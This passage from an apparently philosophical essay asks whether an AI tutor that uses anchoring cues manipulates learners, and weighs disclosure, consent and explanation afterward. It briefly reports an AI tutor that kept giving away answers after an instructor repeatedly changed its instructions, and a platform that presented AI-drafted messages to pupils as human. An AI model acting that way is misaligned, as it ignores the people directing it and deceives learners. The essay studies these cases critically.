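Defenders of nudging can reply that somebody still has to choose which questions come first and what to emphasize. Cass Sunstein argues that such "choice architecture" is inevitable, so objecting to it in general is pointless. Koralus answers that many ways of presenting the same options lead to roughly the same choices, and that calling every unplanned arrangement "architecture" is like calling uncharted rainforest garden design. This answer works better for public policy than for tutoring, because somebody or something plans every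 lesson. Koralus also grants that a tutor's own view will guide which questions the student considers.

The reply is therefore right about order and emphasis, but it doesn't justify the anchor, which the tutor can leave out. It also doesn't make every choice of order equally good. In the sample chat, the tutor first asks how much fencing a yard without a gate would need, and then how a gate changes the total. These questions steer the participant firmly, but the participant can check each answer. If the tutor had been steering toward a wrong equation, the questions would have worked much less well, while an anchor would have worked about as well as it does for the right one.

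A philosophy tutor can be content when a student disagrees, but a Socratic maths tutor has to aim at a particular answer and still let the student see why it is right. Real systems don't always manage this. In the trial by Li and colleagues, the AI still gave away answers to discussion questions after one instructor had changed its instructions several times. *SafeTutors* (2026) tested 11 language models and found that the average rate of what it calls pedagogical harm rose from 17.7 percent in single replies to 77.8 percent in longer conversations.

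### Cues that the tutor explains afterward

A statistics teacher might repeat Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment in class, then show the two groups of students how far apart their average estimates are and explain anchoring. The teacher deliberately distorts the students' estimates for a few minutes, but few people would object, because the students came to learn and the explanation corrects their estimates and teaches them something about their own judgement.

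Ana's tutor could do something similar. Once she has answered, it could tell her that it chose 30 because it was near the truth, and then have her count the countries as Ben did. Her belief would come to rest on the count, so it could be knowledge and not just a true belief. The accounts of manipulation disagree about whether this makes the cue acceptable:

- Tarsney's endpoint test accepts it, because by the end of the lesson Ana is closer to the belief she would endorse.
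- Klenk's account accepts it if the tutor chose the number as part of a plan to show her the reasons, but not if the explanation is an afterthought.
- The hidden-influence view accepts it if the tutor tells her about the method beforehand. If the tutor tells her only afterward, it has still manipulated her for a few minutes.
- Noggle's original view counts it as manipulation, though perhaps permissible, if the tutor knowingly makes her belief worse at first.
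- A strict rule against exploiting biases forbids it, whatever comes later.

A tutor may be able to tell learners about its cues beforehand and still keep much of their effect, as often happened in experiments on disclosed nudges. An adult could agree at the start to a tutor that sometimes uses such cues and always explains them. For a child, a parent or teacher would have to agree, and the child might still not understand what is going on. Pupils in the LearnLM trial gave informed consent to take part, but according to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform presented the tutor to them as human even when an AI had drafted the messages.

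Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people after a change whether they approve of it. A tutor should ask only after it has told the learner about the cue and she has tried a new problem without a cue, because a satisfied learner may be wrong about how much she has learned. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, people who received explanations or tutoring felt better prepared than those who saw only the correct equation, but as a group they did not reliably do better on the test.

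Some evidence suggests that an instructor's explanation adds to what students learn from one another. In *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning*, students in genetics courses answered a question, then discussed it with classmates, heard the instructor explain it, or did both. Those who did both did substantially better on a second, similar question than those who did only one. But classmates give one another reasons as they talk, so this doesn't show that an explanation can make up for a cue that contains no reasons.

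The learner also has to hear the explanation. Tutors in the LearnLM trial often had to step in because the model kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. One tutor said children who already had the answer would typically react with "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" A cue that quickly produces the right answer gives a child a reason to leave before the explanation starts. So an AI tutor that uses such a cue should not mark the problem finished until the child has heard the explanation and solved a changed version.

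If the tutor has to give the explanation anyway, it needs a reason to start with the cue. The statistics teacher has one, because students who see their own estimates shift may take anchoring more seriously than students who only hear about it. A tutor that encourages a discouraged child has one if the child would otherwise skip the problem. Ana's tutor doesn't seem to have one, since Ben's tutor led him to the same answer by starting with the count.
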